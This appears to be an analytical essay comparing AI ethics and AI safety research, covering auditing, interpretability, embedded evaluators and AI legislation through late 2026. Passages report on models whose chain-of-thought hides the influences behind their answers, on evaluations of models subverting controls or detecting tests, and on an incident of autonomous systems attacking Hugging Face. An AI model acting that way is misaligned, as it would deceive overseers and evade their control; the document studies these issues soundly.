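Researchers have worked much more on some forms of pluralistic alignment than on others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 29 papers and classified their aims, counting some papers more than once. Of the 38 classifications, 18 were for representing a population's spread of answers, 16 for steerability, and only 4 for covering several perspectives. The papers most often compared countries, with 17 classifications, although only 6 of those came from peer-reviewed papers.

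Other researchers have borrowed from voting theory. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeatedly draws a jury of simulated raters, estimates from 20 comparisons how much each juror cares about values such as loyalty and equality, and combines their votes under four voting rules, including Borda and Copeland. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that trains a language model directly on pairwise preferences, without reward scores, which in theory gives the best possible guarantee of people's welfare. Elections are an imperfect model because they have a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect more feedback.

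All these proposals assume that raters disagree because they hold different values, but this assumption may be wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some raters may have no settled preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that when several answers to a prompt are acceptable, forcing raters to choose one can make them look more divided than they are. Raters can also make mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three people had labelled as hateful or merely offensive, and concedes that one person's misreading could explain a two-to-one split. A 60–40 vote could come from two groups with opposed values or from a hundred people who are nearly indifferent. Something like max-min training is appropriate only in the first case, because the second has no minority to protect.

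### Who is polled and which groups count

Researchers, not algorithms, have to choose whose preferences to collect. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that when they trained GPT-3 on human feedback, they aligned it mostly to their own preferences and those of the people they paid to label answers. But Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the alignment papers they read named no group whose values the system should follow. The papers that reported the number of raters usually had fewer than 100.

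*Hidden Consensus* cites work by Ali and others, who found that changing the demographic mix of raters can change how the finished model behaves. Polling more people helps only to a limited extent. The PRISM project recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, which is far too few to represent the groups within each one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* provides a way to divide a limited feedback budget between different kinds of people, but the developer first has to specify whose welfare takes priority.

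Some safety researchers think they can leave the question of how to combine people's values for later. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and others, who assume that developers can avoid the worst catastrophes without answering it first. The assumption is plausible for instructions to build a weapon, since hardly any group of raters would want a stranger to have them. It is less reassuring as a general rule, because the pooled reward model gave some harmful answers higher scores than the alternatives even though nobody had asked the raters to reward harm.

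Choosing which groups to compare is just as hard. If Buolamwini and Gebru had divided people only by gender, IBM's highest error rate would have been 20.3%, and dividing them only by skin type would have given 22.4%. They found the 34.7% error rate because they used both at once. Adding age or disability might have revealed an even higher rate, but every extra division leaves fewer people in each group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 groups for the 1,270 parliamentarians, or about one person per group. Researchers therefore have to leave most characteristics out, and they need a reason from outside the data for choosing the ones they keep.

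## A shared technical problem: inspecting and auditing models

Buolamwini and Gebru counted the mistakes of three face-analysis programs without seeing how any of the programs worked. Counting mistakes can show that a system fails a group of people, but not why, and it finds only the failures somebody thought to test for. Both communities therefore want to see how models reach their decisions and want outsiders to be able to check companies' claims about those models.

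### Two reasons to want an explanation

A rejected loan applicant and an engineer need different explanations of the same model. The applicant may want to contest the decision, or she may want recourse, which is AI ethics researchers' term for the ability to alter a decision by changing something within her control. A court may want an explanation to decide whether the lender broke the law. Safety researchers mostly have the engineer in mind, who could use an explanation to notice that the model is about to fail or that it behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

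Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this difference in the research papers they mapped. Ethics papers criticise explanations that are missing, unsuitable or useless to the person who receives them, while safety papers are about understanding, monitoring and controlling a model's behaviour. Lack of recourse is a concern almost only in ethics papers.

The two communities' methods overlap more than their purposes. Both use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output, and autoencoders, which are networks that learn to encode data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias in a model's internal representations, while safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can interpret. Ethics researchers rarely use circuit analysis, which traces a computation through a model's components.

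### One loan decision, explained twice

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an application that would have changed the decision. Suppose a lender's program approves anyone who scores at least 8 on this formula, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in current job

An applicant earns $50,000, owes $20,000 and has been in her job for a year.

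Score = 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 + 1 = 5

She missed the loan by three points, and would have got it if she had repaid $10,000 of her debt, earned $15,000 more, or had three more years in the job. She can use this advice without seeing the formula. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made that point in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed that companies use counterfactuals like these to explain decisions without disclosing their software.

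Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a dollar of debt against a year of work, and the lender will usually choose the weighting. Some counterfactuals are also useless as advice because they involve changes an applicant can't make, such as being five years younger if the program considers age.

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model that reads the whole application and answers yes or no. The model turns the application into a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher with access to these numbers can look for an internal feature, a pattern in the activations that tracks something such as the applicant's race.

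To keep the arithmetic small, imagine a model with only two activations. The researcher writes pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, which is typical of white Americans in one and of Black Americans in the other. The first activation averages 3 for the white names and 1 for the Black names, while the second doesn't change. The first activation therefore carries information about race. (In a real model, this information is usually spread over thousands of activations, so the researcher looks for a combination of them, called a direction.)

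Our applicant's activations are 1.2 and 0.7, and this model approves a loan if the following sum is at least 5:

1.5 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.6

The model rejects her. The researcher then sets the first activation to 2, halfway between the two averages, and leaves the second alone:

1.5 × 2 + 4 × 0.7 = 5.8

After the edit, the model approves her. The edit is needed because a model can represent an applicant's race without using it, and only a changed decision shows that the model used it. Even then, the activation might also represent something else that the names suggest, such as a neighbourhood, in which case the edit removed more than race.

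The applicant could not have learned from the advice about debt that her name counted against her. The edited activation shows this, but she can't get that evidence without the lender's model, and she could do little with it outside a courtroom. An easier way to detect the problem is to submit the same application under another name. This is also a counterfactual, but it is meant for an auditor rather than an applicant, and the researcher's pairs follow the same design.

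### A bias benchmark as a test of honesty

Many language models also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Safety researchers would like to monitor these steps for signs of trouble, but this works only if the steps reflect the process that produces the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now superseded. They biased the models towards particular answers, for example by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A", or by having the user suggest an answer. This reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the source of the bias.

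In another experiment they used BBQ, a benchmark that researchers at New York University had built to detect stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which of them did something wrong, without giving enough information to tell. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about each person and then swapped it between them. Suppose the question is which of two men, one of them Black, was shoplifting, when one kept looking around and the other hurried to the exit. If a model blames the Black man for hurrying and then, after the swap, blames him for looking around, neither reason can be the full explanation. The models often gave stereotypical answers, but their explanations did not mention the stereotype.

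Samuel Bowman worked on both BBQ and the later paper, so the team knew the benchmark well. But they used it to test whether monitoring can be trusted, rather than to measure social bias. Stereotypes were a convenient hidden influence for the experiment, much like the position of option A.

The contact between the two communities seems to have been brief. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test but planted hints in general-knowledge and science questions instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using a hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list unfaithful chains of thought as a concern mostly of safety papers. So ethics researchers have apparently not taken up the subject, although the kind of data they use helped to establish it.

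### Interpretability applied to hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks applied a method from safety research to a standard problem in AI ethics. They asked language models whether to invite job applicants to interview, and varied the race and gender that the applications suggested. Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the instruction stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

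Interview rates for equally qualified applicants then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Every model that showed these differences, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Deleting names would not have been enough to prevent this, because models could also infer race from details such as an applicant's college. The models' chains of thought gave no sign of the bias, consistent with what Turpin and colleagues had found.

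The remedy resembled the edit in the loan example. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a simple artificial dataset. As the model read each application, they shifted its activations to the same position along those directions. This usually reduced the gap to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5, with little loss in the models' general performance. They used openly available models such as Gemma and Mistral because outsiders could not edit the activations of commercial ones.

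Equal interview rates for equal résumés is one standard of fairness. An ethics researcher might object that résumés reflect unequal schools and unequal chances of a first job, and that a small preference for applicants who faced these disadvantages could be defensible. The edit cannot settle this disagreement, but it lets an employer who has chosen equal treatment enforce it more reliably than a sentence in the prompt can.

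Both researchers work on interpretability, and they ran the experiment without a fairness specialist, employer or job applicant. They borrowed the matched application from the study of discrimination, where social scientists had used it on human employers long before language models existed. They also presented the result to safety researchers on LessWrong as a natural example of unfaithful reasoning, so the same experiment served both fairness and safety research.

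Fairness researchers have used a similar technique before. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words, and removed it to make the software less sexist. Three years later Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained, because words with similar gender stereotypes were still close together. Their result is a good reason to judge the newer method by its effect on interview decisions, as Karvonen and Marks did, and to repeat the check whenever the model or the job changes.

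### What audits and capability evaluations look for

An algorithmic audit checks a system against a stated standard. For hiring in the United States, one standard is the four-fifths rule of thumb, which says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a program selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 60%, so the program fails. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network.

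| | Algorithmic audit | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system in use, often with the procedures around it | A model, often before its release |
| Evidence | Rates of error or selection for different groups, and records | The most harmful thing testers can get the model to do |
| Access | Often no more than any customer has | Whatever the developer grants, sometimes before release |
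| Independence | Ranges from journalists who choose their own target to consultants the company hires | Usually specialists who need the developer's permission |
| Consequence | Bad publicity, lawsuits, repairs and, in some places, legal penalties | Extra safeguards or a delayed release, mostly under the developer's own policy |

Audits and capability evaluations differ most in the evidence they rely on. An audit estimates a rate, so a few unusual cases barely change the result. In a capability evaluation, a single success can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon in one of 1,000 attempts, the developer has a serious problem. A thousand failures would be weaker evidence about what the model can do, since a more skilful tester might have succeeded.

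Evaluating whether a model might escape human control is harder still. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured, standard claims about this risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. The four-fifths rule is crude, but two auditors who applied it to the same hiring records would get the same ratio.

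### What an outsider needs to see

Both kinds of examination depend on the company being examined, which decides what to reveal and may be paying for the work. Raji, Xu and colleagues studied this problem from the ethics side in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compared algorithmic audits with audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone would not make companies accountable. Accountability also depends on who chooses the auditor, what access the law guarantees, and whether anyone has to act on the findings. Companies can easily shut out outsiders who have no guaranteed access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting the political advertisements that volunteers saw on the site, saying that the project broke its privacy rules.

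Environmental auditing provides unusually good evidence on how payment affects auditors' reports. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, the improvement can't be credited to the funding alone.

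*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and activations, which let an auditor search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, look for internal features, or train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed to be gone returns. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the code, the company's internal test results and details of how people use the system. Obermeyer and colleagues had something close to outside-the-box access for the hospital algorithm, and would have struggled to trace the bias to cost without it.

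Black-box audits can still be effective. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini re-tested the *Gender Shades* companies and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, with Microsoft's down to about 1.5%. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the original audit, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. So sending in photographs was enough to expose a failure and shame companies into repairing it. Black-box testing is much less adequate for showing that a failure is absent, which is what a developer claims when it calls a model safe to release.

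Casper and colleagues were mostly safety researchers, but they published at FAccT. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites their paper in arguing that even good access comes too late if it begins just before release. A model could cause harm inside the company during training, or detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Ethics researchers have said this about hospitals and courts for years, and Apollo Research reached the same position through its own concerns about safety.

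### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for the work, although the company says pooled or government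 money would be better. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the company is right about the funding.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove material in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which material falls into those categories.

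An early report showed how much this matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that other AI developers would not see it. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it meant, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had warned about this reliance on private judgement about six weeks earlier.

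OpenAI's programme, which began in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and their terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
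- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no payment and can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.
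- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and OpenAI intends to have it test the monitoring systems as well.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

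Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

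OpenAI did not list discrimination among the subjects its four assessors will cover. The first phase focuses on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to a company statement quoted by Mowshowitz, and a model that only its developers use would not be screening job applicants. Anthropic's description of Accenture's work could cover tests for bias but does not mention them, and METR's October assessment was about the pace of research. The ethics community's most likely route into this work is through Hugging Face, because Margaret Mitchell went to work there after Google and Anthropic is in early talks with the company. Those talks may lead to nothing, or to work on something else.

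An assessor with access to unreleased models could add Karvonen and Marks's matched-application test to its other work, and with access to the activations it could look for the cause of any gap. The assessor would learn how the model treats applicants in a test, but not which employers use the model, what instructions they give it, or whether anyone reads the rejected applications, because those records belong to the employers and Anthropic and OpenAI can't give anyone access to them.

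## How laws and government bodies join or separate the two agendas

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which outsiders may examine their models and what those outsiders may publish. A law could take those decisions away from them, but legislators would first have to specify which harms it covers and how severe they must be. Researchers can leave those questions open for years, but companies need answers to know whether they have a legal duty.

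### What triggers a duty in American law

"Safety" has different meanings in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and California's SB 1047, as Tech Policy Press points out. The table compares both with Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination and two later laws on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these, California's SB 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, New York's RAISE Act, that December.

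| | Systems covered | Harm that matters | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (2022) | Any automated system that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to essential services | Discrimination, unsafe operation, loss of privacy, with no minimum | None in law; it recommends testing, notice and a human alternative |
| Colorado (2024 version) | Systems that weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like | Unlawful discrimination, with no minimum number of victims | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notice, a chance to appeal |
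| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits |
| SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
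| RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours |

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53.

An operation is one arithmetic step in training, and 10²⁶ is a hundred million billion billion. Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for how dangerous a model could be, because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. It is a poor proxy for discrimination, since COMPAS and the hospital algorithm needed a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

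SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes discrimination, even when the model is large enough for the law to apply. Suppose a hiring program built on a frontier model wrongly rejects 100,000 people, and each loses $15,000 in wages. The $1.5 billion total wouldn't qualify, because the losses come from many separate decisions and the definition only covers certain kinds of incidents, such as expert help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

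Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 was closer to the ethics community's view than the bill was. He objected that it regulated models by size without considering whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses model size as its starting point but requires much less of companies, mainly that they publish their safety plans and report safety incidents. The lighter requirements probably influenced his decision more than any change in which harms the law covers.

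Both states also have rules on discrimination. California's civil-rights regulator issued rules on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025, and New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Both places therefore regulate both kinds of harm through separate rules with separate enforcers, without ranking the harms. The drawback is that opponents can weaken one set of rules without touching the other.

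### How discrimination left the EU's compulsory list

The European Union tried to rank the two agendas' concerns in one document. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and companies, academics and campaigners commented on them. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk.

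The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In March 2025 the third draft moved it to a second list, of risks that companies could consider. The final code, published that July, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
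- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists non-discrimination among the things to consider. But a company that concludes discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model doesn't have to do anything more about it under this part of the code.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the March draft, as did digital-rights groups. They argued that a code of practice should not narrow a law, and that legislators had already settled the matter because an explanatory passage in the Act includes harmful bias and discrimination in its description of systemic risks. Technology companies pressed for lighter duties throughout. The best legal argument for the shorter list is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the largest models.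 Discrimination is not specific to those models, since small models discriminate too, and the Act has other rules for systems used in hiring or lending.

Each side has a point. The hospital algorithm's bias had nothing to do with high-impact capabilities. But when thousands of employers use the same model, they all get the same bias, and an applicant rejected by one may face that bias again at the next. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the biased models were all biased in the same direction. The rules for hiring software apply to one system at a time, so they could miss a shared bias that an assessment of the underlying model might catch.

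### Renamed institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This exclusion may have changed little in practice, because the institute had mostly studied dangerous capabilities anyway.

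The American changes affected the vocabulary of both AI ethics and AI safety. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had sent its outside partners a new research agreement. The agreement dropped the earlier version's references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

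The Trump administration treated the two communities as a single obstacle, much as Andreessen had in his manifesto, but fairness researchers lost more. The renamed centre still had instructions to study cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so safety researchers could continue to work on these under the heading of security. Fairness researchers had no such alternative, because the phrase "ideological bias" came from people who regarded much of their work as the problem.

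### Triggers in company frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which most leading developers already had. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, and lists the safeguards the company will add once a model reaches it. According to Silva, the frameworks have converged on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold for discrimination.

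Silva mentions two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to withhold a model. Cohere's framework covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. This may be because Cohere sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers presumably worry more about a discrimination claim than about a rogue model.

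A threshold for discrimination is usually omitted, even though the four-fifths rule could supply one. A developer could reply that it doesn't see how employers use its model, so the threshold belongs in rules for employers. That is reasonable for the final hiring decision, but less convincing for a gap that the developer could find before release with its own tests, such as a matched-application test.

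Silva argues that the frameworks also influence research, because they determine which evaluations get built, which affects what research can be funded and published. The argument is plausible, but Silva's count of papers doesn't test it. Safety research was growing before most of the frameworks existed, and the same people's priorities could have produced both the research and the frameworks.

### Who signed against pre-emption

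In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added to a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. This was an attempt at pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The ban would have covered Colorado's discrimination law and any state law like SB 1047, so both communities had a reason to oppose it.

Several coalitions formed within weeks. Together with Encode and two other groups, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025) led 77 organisations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led more than 50 civil-rights groups (Axios, *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*, 2025). Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the letter signed by the broadest coalition, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The table shows which of the best-known organisations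 on each side signed that letter, its successors, and a 2026 letter about workers.

| Organisation | May and June 2025 | July 2025 | November 2025 | Workers' letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR (Gebru's institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | Yes | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leadership Conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encode AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
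| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | No | Yes |

The first four work on civil rights or the social effects of AI. The last four campaign on AI safety, though Encode and ARI also work on issues such as deepfakes and children's use of chatbots. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because groups often prefer to send their own letters.

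The signatories wrote mostly about hiring, housing, health care and children. They mentioned biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure once, at the end of a list of harms that began with rental prices. Safety groups accepted this emphasis and sometimes adopted it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reprinted a statement in which Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, cited deepfake pornography and fraud but did not mention catastrophe.

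In its May letter, the coalition also admitted that the budget bill contained provisions "on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other", but said that the signatories were united on this one. They repeated this in the version that Demand Progress sent to the Senate in June, after senators had made broadband money depend on accepting the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited that vote when the idea returned that autumn.

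The proposed ban on state AI laws returned twice. In a July letter from Demand Progress, the coalition told President Trump that "there is no acceptable version of an AI moratorium", after reports that his AI Action Plan would include pre-emption. In November, Republicans considered adding the ban to the annual defence bill. By then the coalition had more than 250 organisations, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). AI Now, DAIR and the Alliance for Secure AI signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), as did the Costume Designers Guild and OPERA America. The two AI communities were a small part of the coalition, and neither had convened it.

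### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Congress again declined to act, so Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" laws off from some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. None of these measures is a statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*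 (2026) reports that states were passing more AI rules by June.

Colorado nevertheless weakened its discrimination law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The legislature rewrote the law before any court had ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The coalition had protected the right of states to regulate AI, which left them free to loosen their own laws. California and New York have not weakened SB 53 or the RAISE Act in a comparable way.

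In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft federal law with narrower pre-emption, which would have blocked state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data among the laws the draft would override. Such summaries are a simple form of Gebru's datasheets, so the draft would have given up something ethics researchers had worked for in return for federal oversight of the largest developers. Some safety specialists also disliked the bargain. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it unless its pre-emption was narrowed.

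The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas, but would not affect states' general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for children. In November, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let any state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one.

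Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are planning many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A federal floor, which sets a minimum that states can exceed, would also be hard to apply. If federal law required audits and counted incidents that kill at least 50 people, while a state required no audits but counted incidents that kill at least 10, somebody would have to decide which law was more protective.

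### Joint refusals and joint proposals

In the 2025 letters, the two communities voluntarily exchanged endorsements. Neither had power over the other, though a common threat hurried them, as the war had hurried the physicists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory. The terms were easy to check, because anyone can see whether a clause is still in a bill. That makes it simpler to oppose a provision together than to propose one. DAIR and Encode could jointly oppose the ban without agreeing on any threshold in the first table.

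They and their allies have produced some joint proposals, but these are either vague or leave out one side's main concern. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the letter in the last column of the signatories' table, calls for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" and names discrimination, privacy and lost livelihoods as risks. It does not specify what a company would have to do. Still, the Future of Life Institute, a group known for warning about extinction, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress, which suggests that it saw some value in signing a letter about workers' rights.

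Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is more specific. Its 33 principles repeat the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and add demands for off-switches, rights over personal data, and legal liability for developers. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) lists Bengio, Stuart Russell and several trade unions among the supporters, as well as Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now. None of the principles mentions discrimination or bias, and neither did the Asilomar principles nine years earlier. This time, the reason may be that the coalition includes Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and a principle on racial bias could have driven away some of its conservative members.

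California came closer to a bargain. An economic-justice group, Economic Security California Action, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 with Encode, and both bills included plans for a public computing cluster that researchers outside the big companies could use. The bargain gave safety rules to people worried about catastrophe and a step towards public infrastructure to people worried about concentrated power, but it did not cover discrimination.

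The FRONTIER Act involved a similar bargain in Congress, brokered by its sponsors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had signed the letters of 2025, opposed the June draft because its pre-emption clause was too broad. The sponsors narrowed the clause, and *ICYMI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, reports that the group now calls the bill the best proposal so far. Trahan has an interest in presenting events this way, but the clause did change. The safety side gained an ally for new federal duties, and the consumer side kept state powers that it already had.

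Most of the supporters quoted in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, work on AI safety or AI governance, and none is a civil-rights organisation. Civil-rights groups have little reason to campaign for the bill, since it adds no protection against discrimination, though a sponsor's selection of quotations can't show that they oppose it. Not all safety groups support it either. ARI objects that the bill would override state laws at once, with no end date, while the private market for audits would take years to develop. It also fears that courts could apply the override to laws protecting patients and consumers.

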